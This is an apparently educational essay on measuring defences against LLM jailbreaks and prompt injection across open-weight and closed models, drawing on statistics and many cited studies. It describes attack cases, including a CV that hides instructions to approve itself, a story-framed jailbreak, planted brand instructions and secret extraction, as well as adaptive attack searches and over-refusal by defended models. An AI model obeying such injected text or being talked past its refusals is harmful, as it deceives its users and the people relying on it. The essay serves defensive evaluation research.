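# Evaluating language-model defences so that results hold across open-weight and closed models

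## What a defence evaluation measures and how models are reached

A large language model is a program that continues text. After training on a large body of writing, and further training to follow instructions, it can answer questions and draft documents. If a surrounding program gives it tools, it can also search the web or send mail. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons. Attackers look for inputs that get round this training, either to obtain the refused material or to make somebody else's assistant do what they want. A defence is anything added to a model or its surroundings to make such attacks fail.

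A tester evaluates a defence by attacking a model with and without it and comparing how often the attacks succeed. Researchers usually test a few models through whatever service is convenient, then describe the defence as working for language models in general. How far that wider claim holds depends on what they measured and on any systems between their test program and the model.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

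A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a company trains a model to tutor pupils by giving hints but never full answers. A pupil who rewrites an exercise as a scene in a story, and gets the full answer as a line of dialogue, has jailbroken the model.

In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, turning the model against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter whose system scores CVs. One candidate hides text in their CV instructing the model to approve it for interview. The model complies, deceiving the recruiter, who typed nothing unusual.

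*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which defeat the developer's intent, from prompt injections, which defeat the user's. Jailbreaks mostly concern content that is dangerous to the public, while injections typically hurt particular users, for instance by leaking their data or deleting their files. Not everyone uses the terms this way. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, complained that people said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The US standards institute's catalogue of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) includes both "direct" prompt injection, in which the user types the overriding instructions, and "indirect" prompt injection, in which a third party plants them. Only the indirect kind matches the CV case, so anyone comparing two results on "prompt injection" has to check who the attacker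 was.

David C explains that a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers can only make attacks less likely or less damaging. If he is right, an evaluation has to measure how much a defence reduces the rate of successful attacks.

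### Four kinds of defence

The easiest defences to install alter the prompt, the text that goes into the model. Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, so that the last instruction the model receives is the user's.

Other defences alter the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model produces. Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) and StruQ and MetaSecAlign (against prompt injection) all train the model further on examples of attacks. A filter leaves the model unchanged and inspects its inputs, its outputs or both. If the filter flags something, the user gets a stock refusal instead of the answer.

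The last kind of defence changes the permissions of the surrounding program. David C recommends such ordinary, non-AI safeguards and quotes a simple rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A model that reads CVs could then write a score into a field but could not send out invitations. The model is as easy to fool as before, but fooling it achieves less. A tester has to decide in advance whether an attack succeeds when the model attempts the forbidden action or only when the action goes through.

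Other papers group defences differently. Nasr and colleagues have a separate group for defences that rely on a secret. One of these, Data Sentinel, gives a detector model a hidden key to repeat and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign that the input contains an injection. Data Sentinel would be a filter if defences were sorted by what they alter. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) groups detectors of bad prompts and protective system prompts as "prompt-level" defences and calls them model-agnostic. This is true of installation, since anyone can put the same sentence in front of any model, but the sentence may not have the same effect on each model because a prompt defence works only through the model's response to it.

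### Attack success rate, baseline and cost

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that a stated judge (a person, rule or model) counts as achieved within a stated number of attempts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, defines a successful jailbreak formally. An attacker starts from a harmful request P that the model would normally refuse and transforms it into a prompt T(P). The model returns a response R, and the jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R, P) is true. The judge compares R with P and is not shown T(P), because the transformation may hide what the attacker wanted.

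An ASR means little alone. It needs an undefended baseline: the same model at the same endpoint (one model as served by one provider, with given settings, at a given date), under the same attacks, without the defence being tested. The defence effect is the baseline ASR minus the ASR with the defence. Beside it belongs the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses or blocks. Suppose a tester tries 100 attacks and 100 harmless requests, with these results:

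| | Without the defence | With the defence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, of 100 | 40 | 10 | −30 |
| Harmless requests refused, of 100 | 2 | 9 | +7 |

The defence lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 40% to 10%, an effect of 30 percentage points. Reporting this as "75% fewer successful attacks" makes the effect sound larger and leaves out the baseline. If the baseline had been 12%, a defended ASR of 10% would have meant an effect of 2 points, and the defence would have been nearly useless on that model. The "undefended" model still has whatever refusal training its developer gave it, and the endpoint may have its own filters.

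Whether a 30-point drop in ASR justifies a 7-point rise in the false refusal rate depends on what share of requests are attacks. If a service gets 10,000 requests a day and 10 are attacks like those in the test, the defence would stop about 3 more attacks a day and refuse about 700 more harmless requests. Few operators would accept that unless the attacks were very damaging. If a tester leaves out the false refusal rate, a system that refuses everything also looks perfect, with an ASR of zero.

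Some developers do measure both sides. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested filters on the input and output of Anthropic's Claude models, using 5,000 conversations sampled from the company's chat service. Refusals rose by 0.38%, and the computation needed to answer rose by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% and 3.5% extra computation for a later version. The refusal figure comes from a month of "shadow deployment", in which a filter processes live traffic without blocking anything. A first stage that uses little computation passed only about 5.5% of that traffic to a second, larger filter. The two refusal figures are not directly comparable, since the first is a rise over the unfiltered model and the second is the share of requests that the system itself would refuse. Both only approximate a false refusal rate, because not all live traffic is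 harmless.

The ASR also depends on the attacker. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% with an adaptive attack, one designed or searched for against the particular defence. The ASR depends on the model too, even when the defence is a separate filter, because an attack that gets past the filter still fails if the model refuses. To attack Model Armor, a filter sold by Google, the same researchers had to put a model behind it, and they chose Gemini 2.5 Pro.

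### One request, there and back

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A tester without the necessary hardware instead sends each of the hundred attacks in a request over the internet. The request contains the model's name, a list of messages and some settings. The first message is usually the system prompt, which gives the application builder's standing instructions (such as "give hints, never full answers"). A prompt defence often goes here. The user's message follows and contains the attack in a jailbreak test, while in a prompt injection test the attack is in a document or web page that the program adds to the conversation.

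The request may go first to a router, a service that passes each request to one of several inference providers, which are companies that run models on their own hardware and sell access by the token. OpenRouter is one such service. According to its *Provider Routing* documentation, the router by default picks a provider at random, favouring those that score better on price, speed, reliability and a few other measurements. If the request fails, the router tries another provider. Later turns of a conversation stay with one provider while it still has the earlier text in its cache, but a hundred separate attacks can end up at several providers. A provider that does not support one of the tester's settings may still receive the request and ignore the setting, unless the tester forbids this. Testers can avoid being switched between providers by pinning, which means fixing the provider and the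 dated model version for every request. OpenRouter lets them name one exact endpoint and switch off the fallbacks. Naming only the provider is not always enough, because a provider can offer the same model at several endpoints.

The provider's server merges the messages into one text using the chat template, a fixed format with markers that show where the system prompt, the user's words and the model's own replies begin and end. These markers are the model's only formal sign of who is speaking, and they are a weak one. In a 2026 post, Willison reports a finding by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that models cannot reliably use the markers to tell privileged text from untrusted user text. Any defence that relies on the system prompt's authority also depends on these markers.

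The server then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives every possible next token a score. The server draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The draw depends on the sampling temperature T, because a token with score s gets a probability proportional to exp(s/T). Suppose that after an attack only two tokens have a real chance of being drawn, one that opens a refusal, with score 2, and one that opens a compliant answer, with score 1. With the same weights and the same attack, the model starts to comply 27% of the time at temperature 1 and 12% of the time at temperature 0.5.

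Generation stops when the model produces an end marker or reaches the output limit, the maximum number of tokens the tester or provider allows. A low limit can cut off a response before the harmful part, and the judge will then record a failed attack. Providers often use quantization, storing a model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run, which changes the scores slightly. Filters may check the input or output text. The response returns through the router to the tester's program, and the judge assesses it. If the response is a refusal, the tester may not be able to tell from its wording whether the model or a filter produced it.

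In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's name does not identify what a customer is using. They counted 23 providers for DeepSeek-V3/R1 alone, and they warn that a provider may quantize a model, add safety layers, transform prompts or change the default sampling settings. They did not measure how common each practice is. Several of the researchers work for a firm that runs its own routing service, so they have an interest in these differences.

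### Three ways of reaching a model

Testers can run an open-weight model on hardware they control or buy access to it from an inference provider. They can reach a closed model only through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), on a service that the model's developer controls or licenses.

| | Tester's own hardware | Inference provider | Closed API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Tester keeps a copy | Provider runs a copy of public weights | Developer keeps them private |
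| Chat template and precision | Tester chooses | Provider chooses | Developer chooses |
| Temperature and output limit | Tester chooses | Tester asks, provider may ignore | Tester asks, within the developer's limits |
| Filters | Only what the tester adds | Provider may add some | Developer may add some, often out of sight |
| Defences the tester can add | All four kinds | Prompt, filters, permissions | Prompt, filters, permissions; retraining only if the developer sells it |

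Testers who run a model on their own hardware have the most control, because they can hold everything else fixed and change only the defence. But most people use models through a service with its own settings and filters, so the results may not carry over. Open weights also change what a defence protects. NIST notes that anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. A filter around an open-weight model therefore protects one company's product but not the copies that other people run.

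With a closed API, the tester measures the service that users get but cannot test its parts separately. The available settings may also be part of its protection, since NIST lists limits on temperature and on access to the model's token probabilities among the ways to make some attacks less effective. The "undefended" baseline for a closed API is therefore the model plus everything its developer has added around it.

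Suppose the 30-point effect in the worked example came from adding a sentence to the system prompt of one open-weight model, which the tester reached through a router. A second team runs the same weights on its own machines, with the same sentence and attacks, and finds an effect of 12 points. Its chat template might give the system prompt less prominence, its temperature might be lower, or some of the first tester's requests might have reached a provider that stored the model at low precision. A team at a company with a closed model might find almost no effect, because the company's own filter already stops the attacks that the sentence would have stopped. All three did their arithmetic correctly, but their results differ because a defence's measured effect can depend on the rest of the system.

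## What it means for a defence to work across models

A developer who calls a defence "model-agnostic" may mean that anyone can add it to any model, that it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of every model tested, or may be predicting that it will help a model nobody has tested yet. Reading the defence's code is enough to check the first claim. Checking the second requires each model's ASR with and without the defence. Support for the third also depends on how the tester chose the models and how widely their results differ.

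A defence can run on many models without making all of them safer. Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, call their defence model-agnostic because it wraps around a chat model without changing the weights. When they ran one version on six models, the share of unsafe responses fell on five and rose slightly on GLM-5.3 Flash, and the fall was statistically significant on only two. Enmo can be installed on all six, but these results do not guarantee that it would help on a seventh.

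### What a defence needs from the model

In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) separate defences that retrain the model from those that leave it unchanged. They tested five of the second kind: a keyword filter on the input, a safety instruction in the system prompt, a comparison of each prompt with a database of known attacks, a second model that reviews the answer, and a vote among several answers. All five need access only to the model's input and output, so they work with a closed API as well as a downloaded model.

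Defences that limit tool use need control over the program that runs the model's tool calls. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares seven such systems. Two of them, Progent and FORGE, wrap around an existing agent (a model with tools) without changing it. Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules. CaMeL requires users to rewrite the agent, and FIDES requires them to adopt a new planner.

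| What the installer must control | Examples | Where this is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent and received | Safety instructions, Spotlighting, text filters, a reviewing model | Any model, including closed APIs |
| The program that runs tool calls | Progent, FORGE | Any model with tools, if the installer runs the agent |
| The design of the agent | CaMeL, FIDES | Agents that someone builds or rebuilds for the purpose |
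| Token probabilities | Filters that flag text a model finds improbable | Own hardware, or a service that returns probabilities |
| Internal activations | Detectors that read a model's intermediate values as it processes a prompt | Own hardware, or the model's developer |
| Weights | StruQ, SecAlign, Circuit Breakers | Own hardware, or a developer that sells retraining |

A filter for improbable text can protect a closed model by using probabilities from a separate open-weight model. A detector that reads activations is harder to transfer because one model's activations do not correspond to another's, so the detector must be refitted for each model.

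Some defences also contain a language model of their own. Progent uses one to write its rules. Its developers used GPT-4o, while Narisetty and colleagues used the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Jaiswal and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 review the answers of every model they tested. Changing this internal model changes the defence, even if the name stays the same.

Unequal access also distorts comparisons between defences. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that the defence ISE reduced the rate at which models carried out injected instructions by 24 points on average, and SecAlign by 50. But not every defence exists for every model, so the two averages cover different models, which may explain some of the difference. Comparing defences on one model avoids this problem. On the same 1,168 examples, SecAlign raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B processed the embedded text as data by 16.8 points,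 while DefensiveTokens lowered it by 12.5 points because the model more often ignored the text.

### The average effect and the next model

Suppose a tester measures the ASR of six models without and with a defence, using 100 attacks on each. The numbers are invented.

| Model | ASR without, % | ASR with, % | Defence effect, points | Share of successful attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
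| B | 50 | 15 | 35 | 70% |
| C | 40 | 12 | 28 | 70% |
| D | 30 | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| E | 8 | 5 | 3 | 38% |
| F | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The mean defence effect is 21 points. The standard deviation of the six effects, a measure of how far they typically lie from their mean, is 16.6 points. Two different 95% intervals follow:

- for the mean effect, 21 ± 2.57 × 16.6 × √(1/6), or about 4 to 38 points;
- for the effect on one new model, 21 ± 2.57 × 16.6 × √(1 + 1/6), or about −25 to 67 points.

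The multiplier 2.57 comes from the t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. It is larger than the usual 1.96 because six models give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

The interval for the mean is for the average effect across all the models from which these six came. It lies above zero, so the tester can say that the defence helps on average. The other interval, called a prediction interval, is wider because a single new model will differ from the average about as much as A to F differ from one another. It includes zero, so the tester cannot say that the defence will help the next model. Testing more models does little to change this. With 24 models and the same spread, the interval for the mean would shrink to about 14 to 28 points, but the prediction interval would still run from about −14 to 56.

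Testing each model with more attacks would not help much either. With 100 attacks per model, luck in which attacks succeed accounts for only about a tenth of the variance between the six effects, and differences between the models account for the rest.

Both formulas assume that the six models are a random sample and that effects follow a normal (bell-curve) distribution, and neither assumption is safe here. An effect can never exceed the baseline, so an effect of 67 points is impossible on any model with an undefended ASR below 67%. An effect of −25 points would mean that the defence let through an extra quarter of all attacks, and no effect in the table is close to that. The effects also fall into two clusters, 20 to 40 points and 0 to 3 points, whereas a normal distribution would have most values near the middle. Six values are too few to check the shape properly. The prediction interval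 is best read as a warning that the models differ a great deal, and its exact ends are unreliable.

The last column of the table suggests a better forecast. On models A to D, the defence stopped between 67% and 70% of the attacks that had worked without it. This is the pattern to expect if the defence stops each otherwise successful attack with the same probability r, about 0.68 here, whichever model it protects. The drop in ASR, in percentage points, is then r times the baseline, so it is larger on a weak model than on a strong one. If a new model of this kind had a baseline of 45%, the tester could expect a defended ASR of about 14%. The tester noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it still needs to be checked on models outside the six.

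### Models that already resist the attacks

Model F could not have shown an effect above 2 points however good the defence was, because the measure was already close to its lowest value (a floor effect). An excellent defence and a useless one would both be likely to produce F's result of zero.

The results for E and F do not clearly contradict the two-thirds pattern. Eight attacks worked on E and two on F. If each had a one-in-three chance of getting past the defence, five or more of E's eight would do so about 9% of the time, and both of F's about 11% of the time. The pooled results cast more doubt on the pattern, since seven or more of the ten would get past the defence only about 2% of the time. Attacks strong enough to beat a resistant model may also tend to beat the defence, but ten attacks are too few to settle the question.

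Floor effects can come from the task as well as the model. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while reading material that contains injections. They ran the agent with Qwen2.5-7B on their own hardware. They paired eight user tasks from each of three applications with every injection for that application, and ran everything three times.

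| Application | ASR without Progent | ASR with Progent | User tasks completed without | User tasks completed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack (messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace (mail, calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The researchers checked whether a fault in their set-up had caused the zero attack success rates on Workspace. In the run they traced, the model read the injection but went on answering the user's question about appointments. They think a small model asked only to read and summarise tends to keep to that task, whereas the banking and messaging tasks already have it taking actions. Whatever the reason, the Workspace results can't be used to tell whether Progent stops attacks. With Progent, the agent also completed about half as many of its users' tasks there.

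Testing on a model that already resists the attacks can show that a defence raises the attack success rate (ASR) or causes false refusals. However, that model should not count as a success in a statement such as "the defence kept attacks below 5% on four of six models", because its ASR would have been below 5% without the defence.

### Choosing a model panel

The model panel, the set of models on which a tester tries a defence, determines which other models a result can be generalised to. Testers seldom choose the panel by a stated rule. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, reviewed earlier benchmarks and found that in most of them the models were chosen for convenience, by precedent or to suit one experiment. HarmBench covers many models without a sampling strategy, and JailbreakBench gives little reason for its choice of four models.

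MLCommons, a consortium that maintains machine-learning benchmarks, published a jailbreak benchmark in October 2026 with a written procedure for selecting models. The benchmark compares models and does not test an added defence, but someone testing a defence could select models in the same way.

MLCommons started with the open-weight chat models in the catalogue of one inference provider, Together AI, and left closed models for a later version. It removed models with fewer than a billion parameters, models without instruction training, copies repackaged by other people, duplicates that differed only in quantization, and closely related models from the same vendor. It also meant to exclude any model used to build the attacks or judge the responses, but missed one.

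It then sorted the candidates into two size classes, "Accessible" (up to 31 billion parameters) and "Large" (more than 31 billion), and ranked each class by downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face over the previous month. Working down each list, it took at most one model per vendor, aiming for five per class. Eight models completed the test:

| Class | Models |
|---|---|
| Accessible | Gemma 3N E4B (Google), LFM2-24B-A2B (Liquid AI), Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) |
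| Large | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B (Google), GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI), Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI), MiniMax M2.7 |

Ranking by downloads stops testers from picking models that favour their result, and anyone with the same dated lists can repeat the choice. The limit on vendors also has a statistical purpose. The prediction interval assumes unrelated models, but models from one company often share training data and methods, so a second one adds less information than an unrelated model would. Google still appears twice, once in each class. The procedure also limits the results to popular open-weight models available from one provider. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since customers who reach a model through an API don't download it.

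#### What the benchmark found

MLCommons sent each model 264 plainly worded harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories such as violent crime and privacy. It then sent the same requests in disguise, using known jailbreak methods. Its main measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

The non-violating response rate (NVR) is the share of responses that do not break the benchmark's safety standard. "Baseline" here means the plain request. A gap of 10 points means disguising the requests raised the share of unsafe responses by 10 points.

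Over all eight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. Like the mean of 21 in the invented example, this average combines two unlike groups. The three Accessible models had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five Large ones must average about zero if every model counts equally. Maple and colleagues call the difference between the classes preliminary because they tested so few models. It is also sensitive to how one borderline model is classified. Gemma 4 31B is in the Large class, although the size in its name is right at the 31-billion limit. Its gap was negative, so moving it to the Accessible class would cut that class's mean from about 21 points to below 16.

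DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 also had negative gaps, meaning all three models gave fewer unsafe responses to disguised requests than to plain ones. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations. A model may have given a harmless answer because it failed to decode or follow the disguised request. The judge, a group of language models, may have failed to understand a disguised response and passed it as safe. Or the model may have recognised the disguise and refused because of it. Refusing disguised requests protects against known attacks, but such a model might also refuse a harmless request written in the same form. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

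Some indirect evidence suggests that models failed to decode some of the disguised requests. Attacks that encoded the request or used unusual characters were among the least successful, with unsafe rates between 12.0% and 14.9% for their group, while role-play and template attacks reached 35.7%. Chance may also play a part, because each model's baseline rests on 264 responses, which gives a rate near 11% a margin of error of almost 4 points either way. A tester could learn more by sending harmless requests in the same disguises. A model that cannot decode them would give irrelevant answers, a model that objects to the disguise would refuse, and one that judges the content would help. MLCommons says it may separate refusals of the disguise from refusals of the content in future work.

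#### Adapting the method to defences

A defence test needs models with room for improvement, which MLCommons did not select for. Choosing models by popularity could produce a panel of six models like F. *RAISED* (2026), which tests a training method against prompt injection, instead uses two main models from different families with clearly different baseline vulnerability. It separately tests Qwen3.8-27B, which already resists most of the attacks. Keeping that model separate avoids averaging a floor effect into the main result, but choosing models by their baselines gives a tester more freedom to choose favourable ones.

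A tester can combine the two approaches by selecting models with a fixed rule, measuring every undefended baseline, and separating the models with room for improvement from those without before trying the defence on any of them. This requires no extra measurements, because the test needs the baselines anyway. The tester should also keep at least one vulnerable model out of the defence's development, since results on the models used for tuning are weak evidence of how the defence will perform on others.

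A model's size is a poor substitute for measuring its baseline attack success rate. Jaiswal and colleagues found that 71% of their injection prompts worked on the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and none worked on the 4-billion version. With Llama 3.2, the larger model was more vulnerable to their jailbreak prompts, as 36 of 73 worked on the 3-billion version and 7 on the 1-billion version.

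The program around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, took attacks that had succeeded in one agent program and replayed them in others, where only 22% still worked. A model's rank in the panel may therefore change with the program, and results from a panel tested inside one agent support a forecast only for that agent.

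### Where a defence helped one model and not another

Jaiswal and colleagues did not use the same attacks with and without the defences, so their results don't show how much any defence reduced ASR on any model. They tested their five defences on six small open-weight models with 74 prompts, which were longer and more elaborate than the prompts they had used on the undefended models. With the system-prompt defence, ASR on the new prompts was about 39% for Llama 3.2 3B and close to zero for Qwen 3 1.7B and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B. The instruction may have worked better on the latter two, or they may have resisted these prompts without it. Only 1 of 73 jailbreak prompts had succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 1.5B when it was undefended. The defences can still be ranked, since all five faced the same 74 prompts. Review by a second model performed best and keyword filtering worst.

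Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, kept the attacks the same. They compared two short system prompts: a "role" prompt that described the model as a safe assistant, and a "task" prompt that described its task as giving safe answers. They sometimes added three example exchanges to each prompt, either harmless questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals. The main test applied six known jailbreak methods to 520 harmful requests, for a total of 3,120 attacks. They report the share of safe responses, which the table converts to ASR in percent.

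| Model | No defence | Role prompt | Role prompt and harmless examples | Task prompt | Task prompt and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 13.5 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 17.0 |
| Pangu-7B | 15.7 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 21.0 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 48.0 | 9.2 | 14.2 | 22.6 | 27.5 |

The role prompt alone lowered the attack success rate on every line, by 9 to 39 points. But the prediction interval for the reduction on a new model runs from about −18 to 56 points, even with Qwen3-8B's two modes counted as separate models.

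The task prompt with harmless examples affected models very differently. It reduced Qwen3-8B's vulnerability from 24.4% to 2.2%, so a tester who tried it only on that model would have recommended it. But it left Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B more vulnerable than they were with no defence. On a second set of requests, from HarmBench, Llama-2-7B was again more vulnerable with the prompt than without it (14.4% against 10.3%), while Qwen-7B was slightly less vulnerable (19.3% against 23.2%).

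Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. They suggest that examples reinforce an identity but draw the model's attention away from a task. Their results mostly fit this for task prompts but barely do for role prompts. Averaged over all four of their datasets, adding harmless examples to the role prompt lowered the share of safe responses by 0.6 points. If the thinking mode is left out, the share rises by 0.8 points instead, so whether the examples help depends on which models are averaged.

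Results can differ even between two models from the same developer. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) studied planted instructions that made Claude models recommend a brand less often, and tested four added prompts meant to undo this. Only one changed the recommendation rate in the same direction on both Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.6, restoring 28 points on Opus and 14 on Sonnet. With 50 trials per condition, smaller differences could easily be due to chance. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) studied systems in which a language model reports the verdict of a separate logic program. A stricter system prompt cut the mean injection success rate from 61% to 14%, but the paper describes the protection as strongly model-dependent and recommends adjusting it for each model.

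#### A defence tuned on one model

Enmo shows what can happen when developers tune a defence on one model and move it to another. The defence scans the input for suspicious patterns, adds safety guidance to the prompt, marks untrusted text with Spotlighting and replaces some risky answers with refusals. For the first version, Khan and colleagues had a language model propose changes and kept those that improved results on Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku refused many harmless tool tasks, and both changes they kept were, in effect, instructions to refuse less.

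They then applied the tuned version to GPT-5.3-Codex, which had refused none of the harmless requests and so had no excess caution to correct. Enmo raised the success rate of harmful requests from 1.3% to 10.7% on GPT-5.3-Codex, and from 0% to 2.7% on Haiku. The rate of successful injections fell on both models, from 24% to 16% on GPT-5.3-Codex and from 8% to 0% on Haiku. None of these differences was statistically significant with 150 test items, but the success rate of harmful requests on GPT-5.3-Codex rose on every benchmark that measured it.

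After several revisions Khan and colleagues tested six models with 225 attacks each, once per model and condition:

| Model | Unsafe without Enmo, % | Unsafe with Enmo, % | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 12.9 | 7.1 | 0.035 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2 | 3.6 | 0.036 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.210 |
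| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.0 | 4.9 | 0.648 |

Khan and colleagues conclude that Enmo helps most where the model is weakest. The table is consistent with that, but also with a floor effect, because the four models with low baselines had little room to improve. On Haiku 4.5 the rate fell by more than three-quarters, but the drop was not statistically significant. The rise on GLM-5.3 Flash is only two attacks. The two significant results come from eighteen comparisons, of which about one would have p < 0.05 by chance even if Enmo had no effect. The mean effect is 2.8 points, and the prediction interval for a seventh model runs from about −5 to 11.

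Spotlighting, one part of Enmo, reduced successful injections to zero on all six models when used on its own. However, these were fixed attacks, and an adaptive attacker has beaten Spotlighting before. Khan and colleagues advise measuring the undefended model first, always marking untrusted text, and adding Enmo's other parts only where the baseline shows room for improvement.

#### Defences that depend less on the model

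A rule that a separate program enforces does not depend on the model's response, as a prompt defence does, so there is some reason to expect it to work with new models. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether attackers could extract secrets from a model's instructions. Models from three families all leaked every secret, but an output filter let none through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter can look for the secret itself, whichever model wrote the text. This is a favourable case, because the defender knows in advance exactly what must not get out.

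Progent's rules also sit outside the model, and its results held up fairly well on a different one. Its developers reported that it cut the ASR on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, a reduction of 97%. Narisetty and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-7B give a reduction of 84%, and an attack they wrote to mislead the model that sets Progent's rules did no better than the standard one. The difference between the two reductions can't be attributed to the change of model alone, because the replication also used fewer tasks and a weaker model to write the rules. The replication has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers' company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle.

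Even when a defence is enforced outside the model, it can reduce useful work more on one model than on another, because the model still has to finish its work within the rules. The same is true of simpler defences. In *INFUSE*, putting markers around untrusted text lowered the attack success rate on all five models tested, but the amount of useful work lost differed between them. A forecast for a new model therefore has to include false refusals and unfinished tasks as well as successful attacks.

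## What the attacker may know and do

Once a tester has chosen a panel of models, using the same attacker on all of them is hard, because an attacker can see much more of some models than others and the strongest attacks adapt to their target.

### Three levels of access

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access to a model. With full access, the attacker has the weights, can see the model's internal values and compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output. At the middle level, the attacker can only send inputs and receive the output text along with the scores of possible next tokens. At the lowest level, the attacker receives only the text.

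| Access | What the attacker gets | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ("white-box") | Weights, internal values, gradients | Anyone with the hardware | The developer only |
| Outputs with probabilities | Text and token scores | Anyone with the hardware | Only where the API returns scores |
| Text only | Text | Anyone | Any customer |

A tester can therefore attack an open-weight model at all three levels, but can usually attack a closed one only through its text. This makes an equal budget of queries less fair than it looks. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, treat each response as leaking some information about whether an attack will work. If a response leaks at most I bits, and the attacker accepts a probability ε of failing, the number of queries N must satisfy

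N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

An attacker who accepts a one-in-sixteen chance of failure needs log₂(16) = 4 bits of information. That takes at least 1,000 queries if each response leaks 0.004 bits, and at least 100 if each leaks 0.04. These leak rates are invented, but the totals resemble what Kaneko and Baldwin measured on seven models. Attacks that used only the answer needed about a thousand queries, those that also used token probabilities needed about a hundred, and those that used the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen. The models are now old, and the reduction in queries is a rough estimate (elsewhere the paper puts it at about tenfold for both signals together). The number of queries was inversely related to the leak rate only for attacks that adjusted to each response. Attacks that merely reworded a request repeatedly needed far more queries and gained little or nothing from a higher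 leak rate.

Even two text-only tests can differ in strength. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports tests of more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, in which the attacks' success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Using one attacking model with one budget therefore tests the weaker models in a panel more severely than the stronger ones.

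Attackers also differ in how much they know about the defence. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. Nasr and colleagues attacked it on Llama-3.3 70B. Their search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about MELON, and in 95% with the paper and the code. They recommend assuming that attackers know the design, as computer security has long done, and have plenty of computing power. They do not consider a defence secure if an attacker can break it by running a cluster of processors for a day.

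### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second*, the paper in which Nasr and colleagues set out these levels, tests 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. All the attacks repeat one cycle: propose some inputs, score the results, keep the best and use them to propose better ones. The researchers used four families of search:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internals to choose which tokens to change. The researchers consider these unreliable on language models and used them against only one defence.
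- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures, in this case with 32 sessions of five attempts for each target.
- Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, for up to 800 queries.
- Human attackers competed online for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part.

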